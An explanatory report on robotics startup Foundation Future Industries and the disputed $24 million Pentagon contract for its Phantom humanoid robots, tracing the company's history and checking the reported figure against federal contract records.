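# Foundation Future Industries and the reported $24 million Pentagon contract for Phantom humanoid robots

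## The company and the April 2026 reports

Foundation Future Industries is a two-year-old robotics company in San Francisco. It develops humanoid robots, which have two legs, two arms and hands so that they can use places and tools made for people. The company wants armed forces to use its robot, Phantom, for dangerous work that soldiers now do. In April 2026, two American news outlets reported that it had a $24 million contract with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon). Eric Trump, a son of President Donald Trump, advises Foundation and has invested in it.

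Semafor published the first report on 3 April, writing that Foundation had "recently inked a $24 million deal with the Pentagon" and had begun tests in Ukraine with robots that can inspect and transport weapons. The company was training the robots to survey enemy territory and planned to move on to front-line positions, away from civilians. "We want to be able to validate this year and scale next year," said Sankaet Pathak, Foundation's founder and chief executive.

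The second report, Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China*, was based on a television interview with Pathak and Eric Trump on 23 April. It described a contract to test heavy-duty humanoids for breaching, which means forcing a way into a defended building or position. Eric Trump said he had invested because of the pressure to surpass China, and that "we must win this race". Pathak also promoted a successor, Phantom 2, which he expected to be the strongest humanoid robot in the world.

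The contract's existence in that form is now in dispute. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields*, a local report from San Francisco, stated in November 2026 that federal spending records contain no such contract with Foundation. But eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* cites an NBC Bay Area review of federal contracting data that found at least $18 million in military contracts. The April reports do little to settle the matter. Semafor quoted only Pathak, both guests on the Fox programme stood to gain if the company did well, and neither outlet named the military office that signed the deal.

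Other publications repeated the $24 million figure but disagreed about what it covered. The OECD AI incident monitor's *Pentagon Awards $24M Contract for AI-Enabled Humanoid Military Robots* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated 23 April, reports the award as fact. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* describes $24 million in research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force, some of which Foundation inherited when it bought another firm. On 17 November, Wilkins's *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (2026) still referred to a $24 million contract "in place", reportedly the result of the same purchase. Contracts inherited through an acquisition would be much weaker evidence than a new award that the Pentagon had chosen Foundation's robot.

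### Some terms

The dollar figure given for a military contract may be the obligated amount, which is the money the government has committed so far, or the ceiling, which is the most the contract could ever pay. A contract with a $24 million ceiling may therefore have brought in only a small part of that sum. The figure may also refer to a prime award, which is a contract the government makes directly with an organisation, or a subaward, which is a share of such a contract that the holder passes on to someone else. A search of prime awards will miss a company that works only under a subaward.

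In August 2026, after Pathak had spoken publicly about using Phantom to watch the southern US border, a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) spokesperson told Fox News Digital that the department had no non-contractual agreements, pilots or "active prime contracts with Foundation" (*Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance*, 2026). The denial is broad, but it does not cover subawards.

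A quadruped is a four-legged robot, often called a robot dog. An unmanned ground vehicle, or UGV, is a land robot without a crew, usually on wheels or tracks. Teleoperation means that a person controls a robot from a distance. The Next Web reports that Phantom combines supervised teleoperation with some independent operation, and that the ground robots now in military use have wheels, tracks or four legs.

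### The founders

Pathak, Arjun Sethi and Mike LeBlanc started the company in April 2024 under the name Foundation Robotics Labs. That date comes from the company's fundraising pitch, which CNBC obtained and described in a June 2024 report that the New England television channel NECN also carried. The Chinese technology writer 刘 (2026) puts the founding in May 2024 in *特朗普之子入局机器人赛道，联手AMD造人形机器人*.

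Pathak came from financial technology, where he had run a company called Synapse. Sethi was chief executive of Tribe Capital, the venture capital firm that led Foundation's first funding round of $11 million. LeBlanc, the founder with both military and robotics experience, had served 14 years in the Marine Corps and then cofounded Cobalt Robotics, which makes autonomous security guards.

The partnership lasted about two and a half years. Pathak fired LeBlanc on 25 November 2026, and Sethi has also left the company, according to Faisal's *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit* (2026). LeBlanc then sued Foundation and Pathak, alleging wrongful termination, defamation and unpaid wages, as Focal News reported in *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026). No court has ruled on his claims. The company accused him of "embezzlement,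 misappropriation, or fraud" when it dismissed him. The dispute matters for the contract story because LeBlanc and Pathak have spoken most for Foundation in public, and each now has a legal interest in how the company's past looks.

### Synapse

Pathak cofounded Synapse in 2014. Synapse connected financial apps such as Mercury and Dave, which are not banks, to the federally insured banks that held their customers' deposits. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, the month Foundation began, after some of its largest clients had left amid disagreements over customer balances. In June 2024, NECN reported that the collapse had locked more than 100,000 Americans out of accounts holding a combined $265 million. The bankruptcy trustee also found that the partner banks held $85 million less than depositors were owed, and at that point did not know where the money had gone.

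Pathak gave a partial explanation at a creditors' hearing the same month. According to PYMNTS's *Is Former Synapse CEO Already Moving on With a Robotics Startup?*, he said that Synapse may have commingled funds at Evolve, one of its partner banks. Customers' money, the financial apps' money and Synapse's own operating cash may therefore have sat in the same accounts, which makes it hard to work out who owns what. American Banker's *Former Synapse CEO raises $11 million for his new robotics startup* noted in August 2024 that Synapse and the banks also disagreed about the missing money.

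Fortune (2025) reported that, as of March 2025, Pathak had faced no legal consequences and there was no clear evidence of legal wrongdoing, although the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation into Synapse's collapse. Asked whether he had regrets about how he ran the company, Pathak told the magazine, in part, that "there's no shame in failing". Creditors and users were still fighting over millions of dollars when Semafor reported the Pentagon deal, two years after the bankruptcy.

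The bankruptcy of Synapse, a payments business, is a reason to check Foundation's figures against independent records, because part of the problem at Synapse was that nobody could reconcile the accounts. It is weak evidence about whether the robot works or whether the contract exists.

### The General Motors claims

In June 2024, during its first months, Foundation was seeking the last $1 million of its $11 million round, and its pitch to investors focused heavily on General Motors. According to a document CNBC obtained, GM had already committed to invest, would be Foundation's first customer with a targeted purchase order of $300 million, and had agreed to let the startup collect training data in its factories. Foundation wrote that its team was in GM's Mexico factory that week. Somebody shared the pitch in an email group of about 1,500 startup executives and investors.

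GM denied all of this. A spokesman told CNBC that GM executives had met Foundation's a few times, but that GM had allowed no data collection, agreed to no orders and planned no investment. He said GM had "never had an agreement of any kind with the company" and called any claims to the contrary "fabricated". LeBlanc confirmed GM's account by telephone and said he was embarrassed that marketing materials overstated the relationship. He preferred to talk about the engineering, which he called "really incredible". Tribe Capital and Sethi declined to comment, and Pathak did not respond.

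The fundraising continued despite the episode. By late August, Pathak had told the news site TechCrunch that he had raised the $11 million, American Banker reported.

The 2024 episode resembles the later dispute in that a young company tells potential investors that a very large institution has committed itself, and the institution's account appears to differ. It is a reason to doubt Foundation's unsupported claims about a customer. But in 2024 the claims rested only on some meetings, whereas by 2026 Foundation owned a subsidiary with real military research contracts, and the April coverage contains no Pentagon denial comparable to GM's.

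### From factories to defence

Foundation's first plan, pitched in 2024, was for civilian robots that would do people's jobs in factories and warehouses and, later, in the home. During 2025 the company turned towards defence, which surprised some of its staff. A former employee told Focal News that at least two people quit over the change, and said of the move into weaponry, "Nobody was comfortable with it." This account rests on one unnamed source, and "nobody" is presumably too strong, since most of the company evidently stayed.

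The turn was also less sudden than it may have looked from inside the company. A late 2024 FintechSV profile of Pathak already listed "reducing human risk in conflict zones" as part of Foundation's mission, alongside efficiency in labour-intensive industries. Foundation bought Boardwalk Robotics, which had military research contracts, in 2024, if Wilkins has the date right. According to The Next Web, one of the contracts that came with Boardwalk was an Air Force award of about $1.8 million under Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), the US programme that funds small firms' research in phases. Taking research money of this kind still falls short of arming a robot, which is what the former employee was talking about.

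By the autumn of 2025 the company was openly promoting its robots for military use. NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers* described the Phantom MK-1, Foundation's first humanoid, as designed specifically for combat, at a time when major robotics companies had pledged not to weaponise their products. Pathak called the robots a "first line of defense" that would reduce human casualties, and the company was seeking contracts with the Department of Defense. In December he said in Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025) that refusing to weaponise robots "sounds virtuous on face value, but it really isn't". The jobs he listed there were mostly more modest: surveillance, carrying ammunition to soldiers, and going first into a cave or building that might hide enemy fighters. LeBlanc went further and spoke of "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead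 of soldiers".

Foundation kept the factory business as a second market. Assembly Magazine still listed manufacturing and warehouse work among Phantom's uses, and 刘 reported the company's claim in July 2026 that its robots had helped build more than 24,000 vehicles during 2025. When Semafor and Fox Business described Foundation as a maker of battlefield robots in April 2026, the company had presented itself that way for only about half a year.

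### Timeline

- April 2024: Synapse files for bankruptcy; Pathak, Sethi and LeBlanc start Foundation.
- June 2024: General Motors denies having any agreement with Foundation.
- August 2024: Pathak announces that Foundation has raised $11 million.
- 2024: Foundation buys Boardwalk Robotics, by Wilkins's dating.
- August 2025: Pathak, then the only board member, authorises a $4.6 million company loan to himself to buy a home, according to court documents cited by Focal News.
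- October 2025: Foundation unveils the Phantom MK-1.
- Early 2026: Eric Trump becomes an investor and chief strategy adviser, by the company's account to the press.
- February 2026: Foundation says that it has sent two robots to Ukraine, which a journalist on the trip later disputes.
- 3 April 2026: Semafor reports the $24 million deal.
- 23 April 2026: Pathak and Eric Trump discuss the contract on Fox Business.
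- 23 July 2026: Foundation announces a partnership with the chipmaker AMD to build the Phantom MK-2, as 刘 reported.
- August 2026: DHS says that it has no active prime contracts with Foundation.
- 30 October 2026: Foundation fails to pay its employees on time.
- 14 November 2026: Focal News reports that federal spending records contain no $24 million contract with Foundation.
- 25 November 2026: Pathak fires LeBlanc.
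- 2 December 2026: LeBlanc sues Foundation and Pathak in Los Angeles.

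## What the company says the money pays for

Almost everything public about the purpose of the $24 million comes from Foundation's executives and spokespeople, and their descriptions differ.

The $24 million figure appeared three weeks before Semafor reported a deal. In March 2026, TIME's *MARCH OF THE MACHINES*, which also ran as The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), gave it as the combined value of research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force. Levytska (2026), in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company*, repeated the sum on 13 March. In April, Semafor and Fox Business both reported it as a single new award, and a company spokesperson said in Business Insider's *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers* (2026) that Foundation had secured a contract for that amount. By 30 May, The Next Web's *A startup with Eric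 Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots* again referred to multiple contracts. A BBC article based on an interview with Pathak, which Hiru News republished in June, also refers to research contracts.

The April reports probably mistook existing research contracts for a new award. When WIRED asked about the contracts in July, Foundation gave details of five. It had inherited two from Boardwalk, and the other three came through IHMC, the Florida research institute that was Boardwalk's partner. Foundation did not appear to have won any new government money on its own.

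| Date (2026) | Who made the statement, and where | What the money is | Purpose given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | NBC Bay Area, reported by eWeek | Several contracts | Research, logistics and equipment manufacturing |
| March | TIME | Research contracts with three services | None beyond research |
| 3 April | Semafor, no speaker named | One deal | None, though the robots "can inspect and transport weapons" |
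| 23 April | Fox Business, with Pathak and Eric Trump as guests | One contract | Testing heavy-duty humanoids "designed to breach enemy sites" |
| Late April | A Foundation spokesperson, in Business Insider | One contract | None |
| 30 May | The Next Web, drawing on CNBC | Research contracts with three services | Feasibility testing in inspection, logistics and weapons handling |
| June | Pathak to the BBC, republished by Hiru News | Research contracts | A pilot with the US military that covers handling weapons |

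Of the stated purposes, breaching has the weakest support. The phrase about enemy sites in the Fox Business article describes what the robots are for and may not be a term of the contract. Soon afterwards, The Next Web mentioned research agreements for testing humanoids in breaching scenarios, but it did not identify them.

The more mundane descriptions fit better with what Pathak said before the publicity began. In *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, an interview that seems to date from early 2025, Asplund asked him why he had gone into defence. Pathak replied that he had at first wanted to work only on defence. When Foundation started talking to the Defense Department and doing some work for it, the company found that all the first uses the department wanted were in maintenance or logistics. Factories needed the same things, so the company decided to serve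 both.

### Handling weapons, not firing them

Pathak told the BBC that the US military pilot covers handling weapons, not firing them. Within that limit, a robot could pick up a rifle or carry a crate of ammunition.

Headlines about robot soldiers give a different impression. In September, three months after the BBC interview, Tangermann (2026), in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*, still described the money as a recently signed contract "to develop humanoid robot soldiers for war". Some of the confusion comes from how the robot's abilities are summarized. In the article that The Independent (Uganda) reprinted, a Phantom at the company's headquarters "brandishes" a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica M-16, but the article doesn't describe it firing any of them. In Levytska's summary, the robot can "operate" small arms from pistols to M-16 rifles.

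Pathak made the matter less clear by adding that weaponisation was part of the testing in Ukraine. In April he had told Business Insider that the Ukraine test involved only picking up supplies, and in February eWeek had reported that the robots going there would carry no weapons.

### Inspecting and moving weapons

Pathak told the BBC that Phantom follows the same basic procedure for every task. An operator gives the robot a goal, such as moving supplies or mapping the inside of a building. Foundation must have already trained the robot for that task, using demonstrations in video, images and text. The software turns the goal into a plan, and the robot then navigates with the cameras in its helmet and adjusts its movements to its surroundings.

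For inspection, this would mean walking up to an object, looking at it and reporting the findings to a person. It is unclear what the robot would inspect. Semafor mentioned weapons, while the BBC listed "hazard inspection" among the support roles, which presumably means examining something dangerous so that a soldier doesn't have to go near it. Checking a rifle in an armoury is a very different job from approaching a suspected bomb, though a camera on wheels could do a good part of either. eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* (2026) and The Next Web both list inspection among the purposes of the research contracts, so by these accounts the work is funded but still at the stage of finding out whether it is feasible.

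Moving weapons has the same status. The robot would pick up a weapon or ammunition, carry it to where a soldier needs it, and put it down or hand it over. The nearest public example is Foundation's demonstration of loading mortar shells. Focal News reported that the MK-1 failed to complete this task in 15 minutes during a visit in July. Feasibility studies are meant to uncover such problems, so the failure doesn't make the research worthless, but the robot is still a long way from one that a mortar crew could use.

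### Resupply

Foundation has explained resupply better than any other role. In the interview reprinted by The Independent (Uganda), LeBlanc said that troops at the front in Ukraine stay dug into strong positions and are acutely vulnerable to drones whenever they step outside. Soldiers therefore die collecting supplies left outside. The robot would walk out and bring the supplies in while the soldiers stayed under cover. Pathak described the same task to Business Insider: "carry supplies from outside to inside and avoid a soldier getting shot at."

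Logistics appears among the contract's purposes in both February and May, so it is the role most clearly tied to American research money. But Pathak's evidence that the robots can do this work comes from the Ukraine trip, and other people dispute his account of it.

The BBC's list also includes recovering equipment and casualties. The MK-1 can carry only about 44 pounds, which is too little to lift a wounded adult, so casualty recovery would have to wait for the MK-2.

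### Surveying enemy territory

Pathak described the steps of this work most fully in August, when he was proposing Phantom for the southern US border. According to *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance*, the robot would cross rough ground by itself, map its surroundings and tell people apart from other obstacles. "They will detect and then flag and then a human would decide", Pathak said.

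Aerial drones already do much of this, so the case for a humanoid depends on places drones cannot reach. LeBlanc gave low bunkers as an example, and Pathak added tunnels under the border. LeBlanc also suggested that a robot with a heat signature like a person's might confuse enemy surveillance.

The stated reason for sending two robots to Ukraine was reconnaissance, which Pathak told Business Insider was a near-term use. But reconnaissance does not appear in either the February or the May description of what the American contracts cover. According to the company's own statements, Foundation is training for it, and no one has identified an American contract that pays for it.

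### Breaching and the Marine Corps trials

In March, TIME reported that Phantom was due to begin tests with the Marine Corps involving the "methods of entry" course. The tests were meant to train the robots to put explosives on doors so that troops could breach buildings more safely. The course does exist, and a photograph published by the U.S. Marine Corps shows students at the Methods of Entry School bracing themselves as explosives breach a door.

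The robot would carry a charge to the door and attach it, a job that otherwise puts a Marine directly in front of whoever is inside. Presumably it would then move clear. The troops would go in after the explosion. This is a narrower job than "breach enemy sites" suggests, because the robot would not need to search the building or deal with anyone in it.

Pathak also has a larger role in mind, telling the BBC that armed robots could enter and search buildings, where narrow entrances can be lethal. A roboticist who knows Foundation told WIRED anonymously that the idea made sense with "a military hat" on, because soldiers still die in "that first entry through a door", and was surprised that such robots were not already in the field. Robert Griffin, an IHMC researcher who has advised Boardwalk, was much more cautious. He told WIRED that building a robot equivalent of a human soldier involves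 problems across all of robotics.

The door-charge tests are best described as planned. TIME mentioned them separately from the $24 million, so it is unclear whether that money would pay for them. It could, because the Marine Corps is part of the Department of the Navy and a Navy research contract might cover the work. Neither the company nor the Marines has publicly confirmed that the tests took place.

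### Front-line fighting

Combat is the use furthest from being funded. When NBC Bay Area examined the company's contracts in February, Foundation was still discussing weapons with Trump administration officials. LeBlanc told TIME that the aim was a robot able to use "any kind of weapon that a human can". Speaking to the BBC, Pathak used the term "frontline weaponisation" for robots that engage and neutralise threats.

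Pathak described to Business Insider a "surgical" operation, such as extracting a target from a building that an army might otherwise destroy. The robot would have to get in, find the right person among others and bring them out. A human would ordinarily have to approve before it could shoot, although Pathak allows exceptions. He expected humanoids to manage such missions in five to ten years.

In July Pathak told WIRED that Foundation planned to give its robots lethal capabilities soon. "We have some kinetic things we're exploring," he said, referring to weapons systems. He said he would probably unveil something within a couple of months.

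### The timetable

Pathak plans to validate in 2026 and scale up in 2027. The most quoted timeline is from The Next Web, which drew on CNBC to report at the end of May that Foundation was aiming for front-line deployment with the US military within 12 to 18 months. That would mean between May and November 2027.

eWeek, using the same CNBC interview a few days later, reported something much more modest: that the company hoped to *begin testing* its robots with the US military within 12 to 18 months. One of the two must have misread the target. If eWeek was right, then no substantial testing with American troops had begun by June 2026, and the "pilot" Pathak described to the BBC was probably laboratory research or still in preparation. The Next Web's version is also hard to fit with Pathak's five to ten years for complex missions, unless the robots at the front in 2027 would only be carrying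 supplies.

Outside estimates of when humanoid robots will be ready for use vary widely. Colby Adcock, chief executive of the military AI company Scout AI and a board member of a humanoid-robot company, told TIME that humanoid soldiers were "probably a couple years out" from combat. Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer and emeritus professor at MIT, told WIRED that going from a solid laboratory demonstration to a first deployment always takes at least ten years.

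Several of the company's nearer dates have now passed:

- The MK-2 was due in April 2026, according to the TIME article. Foundation Future Industries announced on 7 December that it had launched the robot in November, seven months late.
- Pathak's "couple of months" for unveiling a weapons system ran out in the autumn. The December announcement contains no mention of one. It presents the MK-2 as a machine for heavy industry and defence, and the workplaces it lists are mines, ports, construction sites and production lines.
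- In August Pathak said of the border work that "tomorrow I think we could do a pilot", with something much larger in the next couple of months. Foundation has announced no such pilot since.
- Validation in 2026 has only a few weeks left. Foundation has published no test results from the US military, and a robot launched in November has had little time to produce any.

The company would be in a difficult position to start scaling up in 2027. According to the December announcement, it is still looking for a permanent chief financial officer, and a new director is leading work on that year's financial plan.

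### What officials have said

The only Pentagon statement in the coverage came from a spokesman, who told TIME that the department "continues to explore the development of militarized humanoid prototypes" that would operate alongside soldiers in complex, high-risk environments. The quotation, which The Independent (Uganda) reproduced, confirms official interest in the technology but does not mention Foundation, the $24 million or any particular task. No statement about the award from the Army, Navy, Air Force or Marine Corps has surfaced.

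The company's statements are decent evidence of what it intends. Pathak and LeBlanc said consistently for months that they wanted Phantom to carry supplies first and weapons later, and Pathak volunteered the limit on firing even though it made the project sound less impressive. But interviews cannot establish whether the government made an award, how much it committed, or what work it ordered. In August, four months after the reports of a signed Pentagon deal, Pathak told Fox News Digital that Foundation was in conversations with the Air Force, Navy, Army and DHS, and that "we're starting to negotiate contracts". He may have meant larger contracts to follow the research, but only the contracts themselves or official records of them could show what the government had already agreed to buy.

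## What federal spending records show

Public federal records contain no $24 million contract with Foundation. The closest match is a Navy research contract with IHMC, the Florida institute that works with Foundation's subsidiary, Boardwalk Robotics. The Navy could pay IHMC up to $24.8 million under that contract, but it had committed only $1.26 million. Boardwalk has four federal contracts of its own, which Focal News valued at $3.22 million in total. The reported $24 million is probably the maximum value of IHMC's contract, presented as money that Foundation had already won.

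### How to check a defence award

Most federal contracts appear on USAspending.gov, the government's public spending database. Searching by recipient name can miss some of them, because Foundation has had two names and a contract may be listed under a subsidiary. Searching by Unique Entity ID, a 12-character code that the government gives to each organisation that registers to do business with it, is safer. Boardwalk's is LN78V4K2WL53 and IHMC's is EMXDXET56K76.

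Each contract record also names the recipient's parent company, so a search for the parent should bring up a subsidiary's contracts, but only if the subsidiary updated its registration after it was acquired. A search for Foundation could therefore miss Boardwalk's contracts, which is why Boardwalk needs a separate search.

A contract's page gives both the obligated amount and the ceiling, which may appear there as the "potential" amount. The ceiling includes options, which are work the government can choose to order later. The two amounts can differ greatly. EnvZone's *Award Record* lists a drone contract for Firestorm Labs, a San Diego company, with a ceiling of $100 million. The Air Force obligated $5,000 of that when it made the award.

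For other contracts, the government commits nearly all the money on the first day, so the headline figure alone doesn't show how much it has committed. *DoD Contracts* (2025), a digest of Pentagon announcements, lists a Navy order worth up to $29.9 million, of which the Navy committed $29.6 million immediately.

A second site, SBIR.gov, covers the research programme for small firms and has a page for each company. *ROBOLIGENT, INC*, for example, the page for a four-person robotics firm in Texas, lists two Phase I awards totalling $334,965 and two Phase II awards totalling $2,549,035. Some awards on the site come from civilian agencies rather than the military.

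### What a search can miss

USAspending.gov lists subawards separately from prime awards. Prime award holders must report the larger subawards, but some report late or not at all. For Foundation, this is the most important gap in the records, because the company told WIRED in July that three of its five contracts came through IHMC.

The Pentagon also signs "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the normal procurement rules and often pay for prototypes. USAspending.gov does not cover them reliably. Many go to a consortium, whose manager passes the work to member companies, so the firm that builds the prototype may not appear by name. Foundation could have such an agreement, but the press accounts describe the $24 million as a contract or a group of research contracts.

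Defence contracts take about 90 days to become public. If the Pentagon had signed one with Foundation just before the Semafor report of 3 April, it should have been visible by early July. Focal News published its finding on 14 November, more than seven months after that report, so the delay cannot explain the missing contract.

Secrecy is an even weaker explanation. A company with a classified contract would not normally discuss it on a morning business programme. Secret work is also unlikely in the first two phases of SBIR. The Department of Defense's *DOD SBIR 24.2 BAA PREFACE*, which sets the rules for a 2024 round of proposals, states that the department will not accept classified proposals.

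### The SBIR phases

Some of the reporting on Foundation's money refers to "SBIR Phase III", so it helps to know what the phases are.

Phase I gives a small firm a modest award to find out whether an idea is feasible. The U.S. Army's *Army awards up to $250,000 to small businesses* announced a typical batch of awards to firms whose technology showed technical merit and commercial potential. In 2025 the Air Force paid Ubiquity Robotics $74,863 to study a robot that would move items around bases (*MAGNI ROBOT*, 2025). The same year, the Army gave Organic Robotics Corporation a six-month contract worth up to $249,034, according to HigherGov (2025), which republishes federal contract data.

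Phase II pays for developing and demonstrating the idea. A firm normally must complete Phase I first, although the Army and Air Force run a "Direct to Phase II" route for mature technology. Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities* lists an Air Force call for software to manage fleets of humanoid robots, with up to $2 million for each Phase II award. A company would need twelve awards of the maximum size to reach $24 million.

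Some Phase II awards are much larger. Defense Daily's *Contract Award* reported one of $12.4 million from the Air Force to Episys Science, a California company that makes software for autonomous military systems. It was a "strategic funding increase", which expands a project already under way. SBIR money could in principle account for a figure like Foundation's, but it would take an exceptional award, which should be easy to find.

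Phase III work grows out of an SBIR project and uses money from outside the programme. The Navy's $29.6 million order was Phase III work, and 99% of its money came from a procurement budget, which the Pentagon uses to buy equipment.

An agency can give Phase III work directly to the firm that did the earlier research. The Deep Dive's *Corruption In Plain Sight* explains that the original SBIR competitions already satisfy the federal competition requirement. The Navy gave the same reason for not seeking other bids on its order, citing 15 U.S. Code 638(r)(4). Without this rule, a small firm could spend years developing something and then have to bid against a much larger company to continue the work.

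### Phase III is not approval to be a military vendor

Phase III describes a particular piece of work, so The Next Web was wrong to write that the designation makes Foundation an "approved military vendor". Its exemption from competition covers only work that derives from an earlier SBIR project. The designation doesn't mean anyone has tested the company's robot against a standard, and it doesn't oblige any service to buy one. Any registered firm can bid for ordinary military contracts without Phase III status.

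A company that takes over an SBIR firm's business can inherit its eligibility for Phase III work, so Foundation could plausibly qualify through Boardwalk, although that would not mean it has a contract. If it qualifies, the Army could hire it without inviting rivals to bid on a humanoid that built on one of Boardwalk's old research projects. This may make those research awards worth more to Foundation than their dollar value.

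The Deep Dive describes the $24 million inconsistently, first as a probable total of several research contracts and then as a contract that "includes a Phase III designation". That designation applies to individual contracts, so one of the several might be Phase III, but neither The Deep Dive nor The Next Web gives a contract number to check.

### Boardwalk's contracts

Boardwalk was doing military research three and a half years before Pathak and his partners started Foundation. Inknowvation's *SupplyBot* lists an Army Phase I award of $111,359 that ran from October 2020 to October 2021. Boardwalk proposed a humanoid that could resupply soldiers in extreme terrain that ordinary ground vehicles cannot reach, which is close to the job Foundation now promotes for Phantom.

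Shrewsbury's *Handler* (2023) was a civilian project. NASA paid Boardwalk $156,499 for software that helps a robot recognise objects and work out how to hold them. The software would build a digital copy of the robot's surroundings and match the objects in it to a library of templates. Each template would contain a model of an object and the ways a robot could handle it, including places to grip and paths for moving the hand. A person could adjust the templates through a screen. The project ended in February 2024, two months before Foundation began.

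The third award, worth about $1.8 million, is from the Air Force and came to Foundation when it bought Boardwalk. That amount is typical for a Phase II award.

These three awards total about $2.07 million. If all of them are among the four contracts that Focal News counted, the fourth is worth about $1.15 million. If Focal News left out the NASA award because it isn't military, the other two contracts it counted are worth about $1.31 million together. Either way, Boardwalk's record looks like that of a small research firm. For comparison, Roboligent, which has four employees, has won $2.88 million from SBIR alone.

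Boardwalk's total includes payments for the Army and NASA projects, which finished before Foundation existed. Foundation could have inherited the research, but those payments were never its income.

### The Navy contract with IHMC

After giving Boardwalk's total, Focal News mentioned an award that IHMC had secured a year earlier. The contract that matches this description is N00014-25-C-2410, titled "SquadBot V3: High Performance Humanoid for Urban Outdoor Operations". The Office of Naval Research signed it on 21 August 2025, months before Eric Trump became Foundation's adviser.

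HigherGov (2025) lists the contract as worth up to $24,817,299. By November 2025, the Navy had committed $1,255,777, or 5% of the maximum, and had not yet funded the remaining $23,561,522. A December 2025 update to the federal record left these amounts unchanged.

The contract pays for applied research. The Navy covers IHMC's costs but pays no fee, so IHMC makes no profit. The contract is not an SBIR contract of any phase. IHMC is a nonprofit that does not count as a small business, and it won the contract in an open competition under a general call for research proposals. HigherGov lists 99 bids, though presumably most of them had nothing to do with humanoids.

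The robot in the SquadBot contract is probably Alex, IHMC's own humanoid. Rick's Blog, a Pensacola news site, reported in *IHMC’s Nadia wins 2025 Humanoid Robotics Industry Award* that IHMC retired its previous robot, Nadia, in autumn 2025 to make way for Alex. The Office of Naval Research supports Alex, which IHMC intends for outdoor work in cities and for exploring buildings. The sponsor, timing and purpose all match the contract. *IHMC Unveils Alex*, also from Rick's Blog, quotes project leader Robert Griffin as saying the idea was to push the robot "to go outside of the lab".

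The contract's listed term is only one year, ending on 20 August 2026, which is very short for a research institute to spend $24.8 million. HigherGov estimates that the contract would support 136 full-time workers, apparently by assuming that IHMC would spend the full amount in that year. But IHMC announced Alex as a multiyear project, so the unfunded options probably cover years after the listed end date.

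HigherGov lists no subcontracts under the award. Boardwalk may still have a share, since it is IHMC's research partner and IHMC may not have reported every payment. But the public record shows no money from the award reaching Boardwalk or Foundation.

| Recipient | Agency and contract number | Dates | Work | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boardwalk | Army, W56HVZ-21-C-0049 | October 2020 to October 2021 | SupplyBot, a humanoid for resupplying soldiers | $111,359 |
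| Boardwalk | NASA, 80NSSC23PB374 | July 2023 to February 2024 | Handler, software for recognising and gripping objects | $156,499 |
| Boardwalk | Air Force, number unknown | Unknown | SBIR research | About $1.8 million |
| IHMC | Office of Naval Research, N00014-25-C-2410 | August 2025 to August 2026 | SquadBot V3, a humanoid for outdoor work in cities | $1,255,777 committed, $24,817,299 ceiling |

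### The competing totals

Published figures for Foundation's military funding range from zero to $24 million. The sources, including Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups*, differ in both the amount they report and whose contracts they count.

| Date (2026) | Source | Amount | What the source describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | NBC Bay Area, reported by eWeek | At least $18 million | Foundation's contracts with the Army, Air Force and Navy |
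| March | TIME | $24 million | Research contracts with the same three services |
| 3 April | Semafor | $24 million | One recent deal with the Pentagon |
| 23 April | Fox Business | $24 million | One contract that Foundation had "recently secured" |
| Late April | The Deep Dive | $24 million | Probably a total of several research contracts |
| 14 November | Focal News | $3.22 million | Boardwalk's four contracts, with no $24 million contract for Foundation |
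| 17 November | Wilkins | $24 million | One contract, reportedly from the purchase of Boardwalk |

The $18 million figure is difficult to explain. NBC Bay Area took it from federal contracting data, which is better evidence than an executive's statement, but Boardwalk's contracts account for only $3.22 million of it. That leaves about $14.8 million from other sources. Adding the ceiling of the SquadBot contract would have brought the total to almost $25 million, while adding only the $1.26 million that the Navy had committed would still leave about $13.5 million unexplained.

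Older IHMC contracts are the most likely source. The name SquadBot V3 implies that there were two earlier versions, which the Navy may also have paid for. NBC could also have found subawards from IHMC to Boardwalk that a search of prime awards would miss. Most of the $18 million would belong to IHMC if the source was older contracts, but Foundation's subsidiary would have a real claim to the money if it was subawards.

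### Foundation's own account

Foundation's most useful answer is the list of five contracts it gave WIRED in July. The list broadly matches what Focal News found four months later.

Foundation said it inherited two contracts from Boardwalk, while Focal News counted four. The counts are consistent if the four include the finished Army and NASA projects. The other two would be worth about $2.95 million.

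By Foundation's own description, then, the three contracts that came through another organisation, IHMC, would have to supply about $21 million of the $24 million, or nearly 90%. The company may have a good reason to count them, for example if Boardwalk does much of the work, but no one can judge that unless Foundation gives its share in dollars.

### Which explanation fits

The known contracts give the following totals:

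- Foundation's own contracts: $0
- Boardwalk's four contracts: $3.22 million
- Boardwalk's contracts and the money committed to SquadBot: $4.48 million
- SquadBot's ceiling alone: $24.82 million
- Boardwalk's contracts and SquadBot's ceiling: $28.04 million

Foundation inherited contracts when it bought Boardwalk, but they make up only 13% of the $24 million that Wilkins says came with the purchase. Wilkins's explanation leaves the other $20.8 million unaccounted for.

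Contract ceilings could explain that gap only if Boardwalk had one very unusual contract. Focal News does not specify whether its $3.22 million figure is the obligated amount or the ceiling. If it is the obligated amount, the ceilings would have to total about seven and a half times as much to reach $24 million. Small SBIR awards rarely have differences that large, but Phase III contracts can, as the Firestorm example shows. A Phase III contract with a $20 million ceiling and very little money obligated would fit both The Deep Dive's account and Boardwalk's low total. But such a contract would be in Boardwalk's own records, where anyone looking for the $24 million would probably have noticed the ceiling.

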